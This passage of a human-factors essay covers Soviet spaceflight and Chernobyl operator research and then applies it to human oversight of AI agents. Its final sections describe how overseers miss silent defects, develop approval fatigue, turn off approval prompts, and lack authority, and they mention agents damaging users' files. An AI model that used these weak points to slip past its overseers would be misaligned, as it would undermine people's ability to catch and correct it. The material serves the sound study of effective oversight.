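The psychologists could not reproduce weightlessness, so they used seasickness, which also makes people nauseous and disoriented. From the late 1970s to the mid-1980s, they took a yacht, *Druzhba*, out on the rougher north-eastern waters of Lake Ladoga, with simulators in its cabins. They had built the simulators from household televisions and hand controllers from spacecraft that had flown, and one also used a computer they had assembled. In other experiments, people worked for 72 hours without sleep, stopping only to eat and use the toilet. Some had illusions while they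 worked. The participants were cosmonauts and the specialists who trained them, because nobody else knew the job well enough.

One simulator could produce more than 50 abnormal situations in a spacecraft's air, power and temperature systems, including some that designers had not anticipated. Cosmonauts don't have time to practise every emergency often enough, and they forget the early ones before training ends. N. S. Bannykh of Energia therefore put emergencies in the same class if they made similar demands on the cosmonaut, including similar goals, operative images, predictions, decisions and sequences of actions. People who had practised one emergency did better at others in its class. Bannykh concluded that crews should practise only the most typical emergencies in each class.

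This advice is useful for emergencies that someone has already classified, but it may not help with an unforeseen situation, which a crew can easily mistake for a familiar one. The Soyuz 25 crew applied what they had learned on the simulator to a view it did not fit. Trainers could test for this mistake by including a few emergencies that look typical but need a different response.

G. I. Antonov studied manual docking and found that cosmonauts relied on two parts of the pilots' "image of flight": the instrument image and the picture of position in space. At tens or hundreds of metres from the station, cosmonauts who relied mainly on the displays flew straight past it. In the last few metres they had no time to imagine the movement, and following the displays worked better. Pilots therefore need to practise switching between the two.

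S. V. Bedzyuk analysed real flights and found that cosmonauts became much worse at handling emergencies within 1 to 1.5 months. He recommended refresher training at least that often for dangerous emergencies, and a day or two beforehand for planned operations. Soviet stations adopted this training schedule, and crews still use it on the International Space Station. The finding is also relevant to the designers' claim that automation saves training, because a cosmonaut who backs up the automation but never flies by hand needs regular practice to be useful.

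Kostin and Golikov call the scale of this work unprecedented in the world, but they do not report how many people took part, how large the effects were, or how much worse people did when they were seasick or exhausted. The direction of the results is believable, and the advice about refresher training has been used for decades. A planner who wants to know how much training the classes of emergency could save would have to repeat the experiment.

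### Was American practice so different?

Kostin overstates the contrast between Soviet and American designers when he writes that the Americans gave the crew the leading role from the start and did not develop automatic control modes for their later spacecraft. Mercury was fully automated, and the Americans also tested it without a crew first. Ponomareva, who shares much of Kostin's criticism of Soviet design, says that both countries began with the idea of automating normal control and keeping manual control for emergencies.

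She explains the difference mostly by weight. Vostok weighed about 4.5 tons and had room for duplicates of nearly every vital system. Mercury, at 1.3 to 1.8 tons, lacked that room, so the astronaut had to be the backup. Astronauts soon had to use the manual controls because the guidance system failed so often, and American designers drew their conclusions from this experience. In her view, the two countries eventually converged on semi-automatic control.

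Spare lifting capacity cannot fully explain why Soviet designers relied on automation, because, as Gerovitch points out, they could have used the extra tons for better manual controls. Chertok admitted that Gemini, the American spacecraft after Mercury, outperformed Vostok in every respect although it was almost a ton lighter. Soviet equipment was so unreliable that designers felt they had to include duplicates.

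Kostin and Ponomareva also point to professional tradition, arguing that American spacecraft designers came from aviation and respected pilots, while Soviet designers came from rocketry and had never worked with anyone on board. Some evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Korolev had started out designing gliders, and in a 1963 debate about exploring the Moon, an aircraft designer argued for automatic spacecraft and a rocket designer for crewed ones. An air force institute was responsible for the odd arrangement of Vostok's hand controller, which cosmonauts had blamed on "artillerymen".

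### Did automation follow power?

Gerovitch argues that the division of work between cosmonaut and machine had much to do with the division of power among organisations on the ground. The Soviet Union had no equivalent of NASA. Korolev's bureau designed the spacecraft and had a say in almost everything else, while the air force selected and trained the cosmonauts, who had little influence on design. The argument explains several decisions that are otherwise puzzling:

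- On a spacecraft meant to fly around the Moon, one bureau built the automatic controls and Korolev's built the manual ones for rendezvous. This split limited what the crew could do.
- Mishin wanted to send his own engineers into space. When he reduced the pilot's role in the planned Moon landing, he also reduced the training required, which helped engineers compete with air force pilots for the seat. Gerovitch says only that this may have been a motive.
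- Cosmonauts needed permission from the ground for any critical action, so engineers kept control even when the crew was steering.

Technical reasons mattered too. The Soviet lunar lander had to weigh about a third as much as the American one, so its designers gave the cosmonaut far more to do than on Soyuz. Ponomareva adds that designers first planned Soyuz as part of a lunar spacecraft to be assembled in orbit with five dockings, four of them between craft with no crew, which made automatic docking essential. The rules for docking changed after Soyuz 15 and changed in the opposite direction after Soyuz 25, and these changes matched the latest failure more closely than they matched any known shift in power.

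Gerovitch's argument is most useful for explaining why designers kept a policy and why crews were blamed when they had little control. It cannot show which policy was safer, because a policy backed by a powerful organisation may still be right.

Kostin's most useful point is that ground control is a third party, alongside the crew and the automation. The crews of Soyuz 7 and 8 could have tried to steer when they were 1,000 metres apart, but by the time anyone could give permission, they were too far apart. For these crews, the delay in getting permission mattered as much as the design of the controls. Some of Kostin's remedies, such as having person and machine back each other up, would not have helped them unless ground control had also given up some of its authority.

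In the early 2000s, Kostin and Golikov studied a much calmer version of this problem, storing cargo on the International Space Station. Ground staff decided where everything went and the crew carried out the plan, but several hundred items were unaccounted for. In a laboratory version of the task, people found it easier to follow the ground's plan than to make their own with a computer's help. When the plan contained mistakes, however, following it became about as hard as planning. People then had to work out what was wrong, explain it to the ground and guess how far they could depart from their instructions.

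## What did Chernobyl and other nuclear control rooms show about operators?

The crew of Chernobyl's fourth reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, also had instructions that no longer fit the situation, and they had much less time to work out what was wrong. The reactor exploded during a test on 26 April 1986. Two workers died that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

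The main international reports on the causes of the Chernobyl accident came from INSAG, a group of experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). INSAG and Soviet experts jointly prepared the first, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1. INSAG revised its account of the causes in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, which also includes a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg.

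### The night of the test

A reactor needs cooling water even after it shuts down. If the station lost its outside power supply, the pumps that circulate the water would stop. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International explains that the Chernobyl test was meant to show whether a turbine could power the pumps for a while as it slowed down. The plan called for the reactor to produce at least 700 megawatts of heat.

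1. **Delay.** By noon on 25 April the crew had reduced the reactor to half power. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, later wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the grid dispatcher then made them wait until 23:00, because another power station was late in starting. Meanwhile, xenon built up in the core. Xenon absorbs the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, so the operators had to compensate by withdrawing control rods, which also absorb neutrons.
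2. **Loss of power.** At 00:28 the operators switched from one power-control system to another, and the power fell to 30 megawatts.
3. **Partial recovery.** They withdrew more rods but could only get back to 200 megawatts, about 6% of full power. They decided to run the test anyway.
4. **Test.** At 01:23 they cut off steam to the turbine. It was powering four of the eight pumps, which slowed down with it. Less water flowed through the core, and more of it boiled.
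5. **Shutdown.** Less than a minute later, the crew pressed the emergency button to lower all the rods. The power surged and destroyed the reactor.

### What the displays showed

The most important number that night was the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of control rods' worth of absorption still in the core. The minimum was 15. INSAG-7 explains that a computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin from some 4,000 inputs. No alarm sounded when the margin fell too low, and the computer became unreliable around the time of the test. INSAG thought the operator probably did not know the margin at the critical time.

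The information model also had a gap at low power. The automatic system that used detectors inside the core worked only above 10% of full power. Below that, the operators had to rely mainly on detectors outside the core, all placed at its mid-height. These could not show whether the power was concentrated at the top or the bottom, and that night the two halves were behaving almost like separate reactors. Shteynberg's commission wrote that an operator in these conditions works "blindly". The operators knew how to work this way when starting up a reactor free of xenon, but had little or no experience of doing so with a reactor full of xenon.

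Controlling the reactor at low power could take up to 1,000 manipulations an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. The operators were extremely active, so the passive watching that Zavalova and her colleagues blamed for late takeovers cannot explain this accident. They still could not learn from this work what their instruments did not show.

### Why the shutdown added power

In this type of reactor, more steam could speed up the chain reaction, which produced more heat and still more steam. Other effects kept this in check in normal operation. But the steam effect grew stronger as operators withdrew rods, and with so few left in the core it overwhelmed the others. INSAG-7 says that the operators thought they needed the minimum margin to keep the power evenly spread. They did not know that it also limited the steam effect. Their understanding of the margin was an operative image in Oshanin's sense,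 good enough for the routine task but missing the property that mattered when few rods were left.

The rods had a second flaw. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When the rod was fully up, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water below it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so a descending rod at first sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core by replacing water with graphite. At 0.4 metres a second, the graphite took about three seconds to pass through that water, and full insertion took 18 seconds.

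The commission cites later calculations of how the effect of an emergency shutdown depended on the margin. With about 30 rods' worth left in the core, a shutdown strongly slowed the reaction. With 15, it slowed the reaction only weakly in the first six seconds, and with 7, it sped the reaction up for the first eight.

INSAG does not claim to know what started the surge, but considers the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". A failed pump or a burst fuel channel could also have started a similar accident.

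Engineers had discovered the rod effect in late 1983 while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and this same unit at Chernobyl. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but did not make them. The operators' instructions did not mention the effect, but the designers knew about it, so this was not an unforeseen situation in Golikov's sense.

### From violations to design

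INSAG based its first report, INSAG-1, on what Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna in August 1986. The experts brought a long document, the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy's *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (1986). Their leader, Valery Legasov, emphasised violations of the safety rules, according to Nuclear Engineering International. INSAG-1 placed the root cause in the "so-called human element", a phrase quoted in *Human Factors in Large-Scale Technological Systems' Accidents*. However, INSAG warned that it would be surprising if a report written so quickly were right in every detail.

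The official Soviet account called the accident an extremely improbable combination of violations. This assumes that the violations were independent. If six independent violations each happen on one night in ten, all six will coincide on one night in a million, but if the first makes the others almost certain, they will coincide on nearly one night in ten. At Chernobyl, the delay caused xenon to build up, the xenon led the operators to withdraw control rods, and withdrawing them made both the steam and the emergency shutdown dangerous.

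By 1992 INSAG had withdrawn or changed most of the specific charges.

| Charge in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The crew ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which was forbidden | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| An operator's error made the power fall to 30 megawatts | There was apparently no error as such, and the cause is unknown |
| They switched off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had approved this, and it did not affect the accident |
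| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| They disabled the protection against low water in the steam drums | They did not, though they technically broke a rule by failing to reset one of its two levels |
| They ran with too small a margin | They did, but it mattered for reasons that INSAG had not understood in 1986 |

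INSAG-7 still holds the crew responsible for several things:

- They let the margin fall below the minimum, for several hours on 25 April and again by 01:00 on 26 April.
- They raised nearly all the rods so far that even well-designed rods could not have slowed the reactor quickly.
- They changed the test on the spot, although they knew that the reactor was in a very different state from the one planned. INSAG judged this the worst of their faults.
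- They let the flow through some pumps exceed its limit.
- They treated safety systems too lightly, running at half power for about 11 hours without emergency cooling.
- They did not recognise the danger of letting water enter the core close to boiling.

Dyatlov wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the last criticism rested on a false assumption about the flow of water. He had been convicted over the accident and had an obvious interest in the matter, but he also knew the plant well.

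Criticizing the operators for the rod positions is partly unfair. INSAG wrote that avoiding such positions should be "second nature" to responsible operators. But it also found that the staff believed any arrangement was safe as long as the margin was at least 15, and that nobody seems to have given them a policy on rod positions. They could hardly have learned from experience to avoid the danger, because it had never appeared before.

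The criticism of the changed test is much stronger. The crew knew that the power was less than a third of what the plan required, and they needed no secret knowledge to stop and ask for advice. But stopping might not have saved them once they had withdrawn so many rods, because the obvious way to shut down the reactor was the emergency button. Their best chance was probably earlier, when the power first collapsed and they chose to raise it again.

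### Munipov's defence of the operators

In 1992 the Moscow ergonomist Vladimir Munipov asked in the title of an article whether the Chernobyl operators were criminals or victims. *Disregarding Ergonomic Design Principles* (ILO Encyclopaedia, 2011), a later English version of his argument, describes how the shift supervisor, A. F. Akimov, kept telling his parents as he was dying of radiation sickness that he had done everything correctly and could not understand what had happened. Munipov argues that Akimov acted correctly given his instructions and his mental picture of the reactor, but that the reactor did not match that picture. He concludes that the main cause of the accident was poorly designed interaction between people and machine.

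He counts six gross errors and violations by the staff, and writes that the deputy chief engineer shouted at the operators until they raised the power. He is harsher than INSAG on one point, calling the loss of emergency cooling one of the most fatal errors, while INSAG thought it made no difference.

INSAG-7 supports much of his case, including his claims that the margin was badly displayed and that operators lacked essential knowledge. Shteynberg's commission adds that psychologists had studied the Chernobyl staff before and after the accident and found them "no better, but no worse" than staff at other nuclear plants. The commission does not give the scores, but if the finding is right, screening operators for unsuitable traits would probably not have prevented the accident.

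Munipov goes too far in treating the interaction as the main cause. A clear display of the margin would have helped only if the operators had also known why the number mattered. On 25 April the plant's computer recorded a margin of 13.2 rods, already below the minimum, and the reactor kept running. Changing the design of the rods, by contrast, would have made Akimov's understanding of the reactor correct without his having to learn anything new.

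The repairs after the accident support this view. Engineers put a numerical display of the margin in control rooms, but they also redesigned the rods, cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12, and added an emergency system that acts within 2.5 seconds.

His argument about blame is stronger than his argument about causes. The court convicted six people, all from the plant's management. It relied mainly on the plant's designers as technical experts and judged the staff by instructions the designers had written. INSAG later found that several of the supposed violations had broken no rule, which shows how misleading such evidence can be. The operators were victims of a dangerous design, but that does not justify the decision to continue the test.

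### Galaktionov's control rooms

Soviet psychologists had worked for years on matching displays to operators' understanding. Anatoly Galaktionov, who trained as an engineer-physicist, designed illuminated mimic diagrams for a concrete plant, a cement works and the nuclear icebreaker *Lenin*. In 1978 he published a book on designing automated process control, and in 1980 he joined Venda's laboratory at the Institute of Psychology.

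Galaktionov thought that an operator's wider knowledge of a plant, the "conceptual model", consisted of five models that the operator used in different conditions. The examples here are invented.

| Model | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technological | Equipment and its connections | This pump feeds that cooling loop |
| Functional | States of the process and how they affect one another | Poor cooling overheats the fuel |
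| Cause and effect | Links between changes in readings | When the flow reading falls, the temperature reading will rise |
| Algorithmic | Checks that identify an event | If the flow is low and the pump draws no current, the pump has stopped |
| Pattern | A whole set of readings, recognised at once | "That's a stopped pump" |

Galaktionov plotted the time operators took to solve problems, or the errors they made, against how long they had trained, to see how they developed these models. Operators improved unevenly, and each person's curve had its own shape, with recognisable stretches that he took as signs of different models. A trainer could therefore follow an operator's thinking without special equipment. But a bump in the curve might also come from fatigue or a harder problem, so he compared the curves with eye movements and questionnaires. Later accounts describe a large body of data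 but do not give the number of operators or the size of the effects.

His design rule was that a display should match both the plant and the operator's models, especially their causal links. To apply this rule, he drew each model as a graph of points joined by arrows, with no closed loops. Such a graph works for a stopped pump, but the danger at Chernobyl was a loop in which steam raised the power and the added power made more steam. A designer could draw the loop as a series of steps, but the drawing might not show how fast the power could run out of control.

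A graph can also contain only the links that somebody tells the psychologist about. If the reactor's designers left out the effect of the graphite, Galaktionov's method would have produced a clear display of the wrong model. It is also not settled how much these models matter to performance. In *Structure of conceptual models in the senior operating staff of nuclear power plants* (2017), Oboznov, Chernetskaya and Bessonova were still studying how the models relate to operators' efficiency.

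### Hungarian crews on a simulator

Members of a control room crew also need to understand an emergency in compatible ways. The Budapest psychologists Antalovits and Izsó tested this in April and May 1996 with ten five-person nuclear power crews in Hungary, whose only nuclear station is at Paks. *A Methodology for Assessing and Developing Teamwork in Cognitively Demanding Jobs* (1999) describes the study, which took place during the crews' regular refresher training.

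Each crew dealt with a simulated leak in a steam generator, which the training staff had divided into six key situations, such as identifying the leak and keeping the feed-water pumps running. After the exercise, each operator compared the situations in pairs and said which had been harder for the crew. A computer checked the answers for contradictions, such as ranking A above B, B above C and C above A. The operators then rated their own and one another's performance, watched a video of the hardest moment and discussed the results. The debriefing began immediately after the exercise because, according to *Fundamentals of the Model Behind the COSMOS Methodology Used for Team Assessment* (Izsó, 2001), operators at that point remember the details clearly and still have strong feelings about what happened.

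The first crew's results were lost to a technical fault, leaving 45 operators. Of these, 39 contradicted themselves fewer than three times. Someone answering at random would be that consistent only about 12% of the time, so most operators had a definite opinion. Eight of the nine crews also agreed significantly on the order of difficulty.

In the ninth crew, the reactor operator and turbine mechanic were each perfectly consistent, so an instructor who tested them separately might have found nothing wrong. But they disagreed with each other. The reactor operator thought the failure of a main circulating pump was the easiest situation, while the mechanic ranked it second hardest. Antalovits and Izsó conclude that each had judged from the viewpoint of their own job, although the instructions were to judge for the whole crew.

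The study shows that the method can reveal such disagreements, but not that it makes crews safer. It had no comparison group, and the researchers did not report whether crews handled later emergencies better. Operators repeat their ratings when they disagree too much, so some of the agreement may come from pressure to conform. A crew can also agree on something false. At Chernobyl, apparently nobody in the control room doubted that the emergency button would stop the reactor.

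The Hungarian work at least reached the control room staff. By 2001, according to Izsó, the Hungarian version of the method was in routine use. The same researchers later helped a Hungarian nuclear plant analyse safety incidents for eight years, as Antalovits, Izsó and Suplicz (2018) describe in *Factual Results of an Eight Year Application of the SOL Safety Event Analysis Methodology*.

### Why Soviet plants made so little use of the research

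Munipov writes in the ILO Encyclopaedia that designers did not use ergonomics when they planned control rooms for Soviet nuclear plants. As an ergonomist he had a professional interest in saying so, but he gives some specific evidence. In 1985 he presented a report on the human side of the Three Mile Island accident, and officials did not pass it on to the people responsible for the safety of nuclear plants. In 1988, two years after Chernobyl, the nuclear power ministry replied to an official inquiry that it would need no specialists in human engineering between 1990 and 2000, because no plant had asked for any.

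Secrecy explains part of the gap. In 1976 the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa warned that calculations of the risk of nuclear accidents left out human error, though Kotik's textbook had included the operator in such calculations seven years earlier. A Soviet popular science magazine rejected Kapitsa's paper, saying it would frighten the public. Operators had not been told about the danger, so they could not ask for displays that showed it better.

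The timing of the design also mattered. According to Shteynberg's commission, the ministry in charge approved the technical design of the first reactor of this type in October 1967, and nobody redeveloped it for the later ones. Engineering psychology was then less than ten years old, and Galaktionov's book on process control came out eleven years later. He later wrote recommendations for nuclear power stations at the institute that had designed the Chernobyl reactor, but apparently only after the accident.

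The industry made some use of psychology. *The Experience of Psychological Service of Rosenergoatom* (Chernetckaia, 2016) reports that Russian nuclear plants began to set up psychophysiological laboratories in 1982. Plants could use these laboratories to study and support their staff without changing the reactor or its control room. They would have needed the designers' cooperation to act on Galaktionov's work, and the designers had little reason to give it. Until 1984, the body that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

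The industry also ignored its own engineers, so the gap can be explained without assuming contempt for psychology. The commissions that started up the two reactors in 1983 proposed limiting how far operators could raise the rods and changing the rods themselves, but neither happened before the accident. Six months before the explosion, a safety inspector at the Kursk nuclear plant wrote to Moscow about faults in the reactor and its rods, but the supervising committee called his argument groundless.

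## Which findings apply to people who oversee AI?

The inspector at Kursk saw faults in the reactor but had no power to get them corrected. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes both monitoring and the power to intervene in its definition of human oversight. The definition was developed from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It describes oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to particular people, who monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Their oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

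The definition allows three kinds of success, each harder than the last. In a handover, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person finds faulty output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person corrects the AI when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right. At best, the two do better together than either would alone.

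The Soviet flight experiments were about handovers. The recent studies of AI are mostly about error detection, because the overseer usually reviews work the AI has already finished. So a Soviet finding about taking over an aircraft may not hold for someone checking a program an AI has written.

### Losing readiness

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people stay alert when an AI agent does the work. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself. They had 36 people produce six short Python functions with a coding agent, which wrote its changes straight into the file. Each person had two tasks of each of these kinds:

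- The agent's code was correct.
- The code had a visible defect, which made the supplied tests fail.
- The code had a silent defect, which passed the supplied tests but broke one of the requirements.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result, or 39%. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a visible failure followed by a correct task.

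The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence of a very quick loss of readiness. The two groups' totals also add up to 13 fixed defects out of 35, while the 40% reported for the same tasks implies 14. If the missing one belongs to the smaller group, its success rate doubles. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, so they were not passive in the way that pilots on autopilot were. Those who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, and took 10.8 minutes on average rather than 5.8. They were probably reading and thinking while not typing. This fits the Soviet finding that pilots who followed a director display were busy but understood the flight poorly. It also suggests that counting clicks is a bad way to tell whether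 an overseer is engaged.

The experiment can't test the strong form of the active operator principle. Everyone had to use the agent, so there was no group that routinely wrote part of the code and could be compared with a group that only reviewed it.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners in Python fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If using agents reduces programming skill, people will therefore get worse at overseeing them.

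Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is already happening, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They want overseers to do the task regularly without AI, and to rotate between assisted and unassisted work. This is close to Bainbridge's advice to give operators a period of manual control on every shift, and they cite her paper as their starting point. They report no experiment of their own, and some of the evidence they review is indirect, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model.

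*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that overseers may lose their skills when agents work faster than people can review. To measure the loss, researchers would have to test the same overseers over months, with and without unassisted practice. The evidence so far supports the weaker conclusion that people check less well when nothing prompts them to. It doesn't show how much routine work overseers need to keep doing.

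### A picture of what the AI is doing

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops where people worked out what they needed to see while overseeing an AI system. There were four groups of three people, all computer scientists or psychologists who had graded tests before. Each participant had 20 minutes to oversee the AI system's marking of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

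Most of them started to mark every answer themselves and compare their mark with the AI's, but they soon found this slow and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had made them fall back on their old exam-grading habits. Another thought overseeing would have been easier if they had known more about the system.

Oshanin's concept of the operative image explains this well. A grader needs a picture of the student's answer, while an overseer needs a picture of where the AI is likely to go wrong, and the sheets supported only the first. When the groups designed their own displays, they added the AI's confidence in each mark and ways to pick out unusual answers. Two groups left out an "accept" button for each test so that overseers would not feel obliged to judge every test.

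The workshops show what overseers want, which may differ from what helps them. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many wrong marks people caught with either the original sheets or the new designs.

The programming experiment gives firmer evidence about what an overseer's picture of the task should include. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to know what the code was supposed to do and notice which requirement nobody had tested. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in this task but only 8% in another, so an overseer who is good at finding one kind of error may miss nearly all errors of another kind.

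Some agents' displays leave out the fact that the overseer most needs, as the valve indicator at Three Mile Island did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files. In 31 of them, the user had to approve a command without seeing what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

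These studies support the conclusion that an overseer needs a picture suited to the job. They don't settle Oshanin's bolder claim that a simplified and distorted picture works better than a complete one. Researchers could test that claim by planting the same errors for two groups of overseers, then giving one group the agent's full record and the other a short summary of the agent's effects.

### What checkers catch

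The programming experiment supplies the figure that Gubinsky's formula most needs, the share of errors that a checker catches, though only for one small job. If an agent makes silent mistakes in 10% of its tasks and reviewers fix 39% of those mistakes without spoiling any correct work, about 6% of the finished work will still be wrong.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where the checks failed.

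| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a result | 71 |
| The person checked beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| The checks addressed risks in the task's requirements | 40 |
| A check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The person recognised the defect | 30 |
| The person fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest loss, from 65 tasks to 40, came from checks that were too general, such as running the supplied example again or telling the agent to "check" its code. An agent that has misread a requirement may well misread it again when it checks its own work. Kotik described the same weakness of self-checking in pilots who reread an altimeter. In five tasks, people produced evidence of the defect but didn't see what it meant.

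People seldom knew when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so a manager who asks reviewers whether they are sure will learn very little. Asking how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. But the rating was useful only for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than others.

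Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch also did not distinguish the defects people fixed from those they missed. Eye movements seemed to distinguish them at first, but the difference in saccade rate disappeared when the researchers compared each person's success with the same person's failure. These results are weak evidence against the Soviet hope of predicting errors from measurements of the operator's body. They are not a fair test of Kostin's method, because he looked for single long gaps between saccades, which an average over a whole task would hide.

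Outside the laboratory, many users let AI agents act without asking for approval. Users had done this in 80 of the 290 reports about files, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in one session. The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval does harm, but they do show that requiring approval can push people to turn the requirement off.

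According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, which both offer AI agents, name approval fatigue as a core weakness. People get used to approval prompts and start to approve actions without reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating a long run of approvals as a preference, because it may reflect this fatigue. A designer who gives the system more autonomy on the basis of those approvals could make it less safe.

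Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the overseer catches. If the overseer misses too many, the employer can order a break, a change of task or more training. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that overseers may learn to score well instead of doing the job, for instance by looking only for the kinds of error the employer plants.

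Studies of AI support this conclusion more strongly than the other four. The 39% figure should not be generalized far, because it comes from short tasks and a few selected defects.

### Taking control

An overseer who has found an error still needs a way to act on it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two positions by what happens if the person does nothing. In one, the process stops, and in the other it continues, though the person can redirect it. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the change comes between level five, where the computer waits for approval, and level six, where it acts unless somebody vetoes the action in time.

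The crew of the first Soyuz T had to give their approval during the approach, and their slow answer disrupted an approach that was going well. A user who has to approve each of an AI's commands has the same role. Baum and Laux argue that the oversight the law requires is a different job, for someone outside the normal process who is truly prepared and able to intervene. One person can hold both roles, but approving commands all day is poor preparation for intervening.

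The design of the control also affects what an overseer can do. The *Singapore Consensus* describes two options in Amazon's service for building agents. In one, the user only confirms a proposed action. In the other, the agent returns the action to the user, who can change its details before it runs. The second seems safer when an action is almost right, because a user who can only say yes or no may approve an action with a small error to avoid starting again.

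In the programming experiment, using the controls was the easy part. People who recognised a defect by testing for it fixed it in 26 of 30 cases. But the functions were short and mistakes did no damage. Once an agent has deleted files or sent a payment, it is too late for a stop button, and the overseer needs a way to reverse the action.

The experiment also came close to testing rehearsal. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks, then saw how their solutions had performed, and fixed 51% in the next round. They did extra checks just as often, but aimed them better and recognised more of what they found. The pilots whom Zavalova and her colleagues studied also learned to distrust a faulty director only after it had misled them. Ordinary practice could explain some of the improvement, because nobody did the second round without the feedback.

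So the evidence doesn't settle whether this conclusion holds for AI. Settling it would require an experiment in which a running agent starts to do harm and researchers time how quickly people stop it and repair the damage, with and without drills. Until someone does this, spacecraft remain a better source of evidence about backup controls than AI.

### Responsibility and authority

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes overseers who had to review an AI learning assistant's conversations but had little power to change the assistant. For three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed its conversations with 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The project used these comments only once, in the ninth week, to rewrite the assistant's instructions, because the lecturer wanted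 to judge the quality of the comments before letting them change the assistant.

The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether it did any good. In the first workshop, after six weeks, seven of the eight raised this concern. The researchers then added six features, including a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing them with other tutors and a way to send messages to students. The tutors liked several of these, and seven tutors reported a greater sense of mastery. But in the second workshop all eight were still unsure what effect their comments had. They also lacked an agreed goal. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another.

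Faas and colleagues conclude that if overseers' actions don't affect how the system later behaves, no interface can make up for that. This seems right for this course, though they studied only eight people and did not count how many of the assistant's errors the tutors missed. The study shows how overseers can lose motivation when they have no influence. It doesn't test Kostin's claim about blame, because nobody blamed the tutors for what the assistant said.

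The programmers, by contrast, could inspect, test and change every line, yet they left most of the silent defects in the code they handed over. One accepted code without understanding all of it because the tests had passed. Less experienced participants fixed fewer defects but were not correspondingly less confident. Full authority is therefore not enough to make someone a good overseer. This supports the fairer version of Kostin's rule, that a responsible person also needs the information and time to do better.

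Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" when an organisation gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Whether it is fair to blame those people is a moral question that experiments cannot settle. The studies of AI can only show what an overseer could know and do, and in both of these cases the overseer lacked something essential.

### What Article 14 asks for

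The European Union has made some of these conditions law in its AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems for identifying people by their faces or other bodily features, so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the organisations that use these systems. Together, the two articles address all five conclusions, some more fully than others.

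| Conclusion | What Articles 14 and 26(2) require | What they do not spell out |
|---|---|---|
| Passive monitors lose readiness | Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias | Any practice without AI, or any share of the work |
| Overseers need a picture of the system | They must be able to understand its abilities and limits and interpret its output | What the display has to show |
| Checks are worth what the checker catches | They must be able to monitor for anomalies and unexpected performance | What share of errors they must catch |
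| Backup controls must be usable and rehearsed | They must be able to override the output and bring the system to a safe stop | Drills |
| Responsibility requires authority | Organisations must choose overseers with competence, training, authority and support | How much time they need |

The requirement about automation bias looks weak given the experiments. Dissanayake and colleagues told every participant that the supplied tests did not cover all the requirements, but they still missed most of the silent defects and were highly confident. The warning clearly wasn't enough, though without an unwarned group we can't tell how much it helped.

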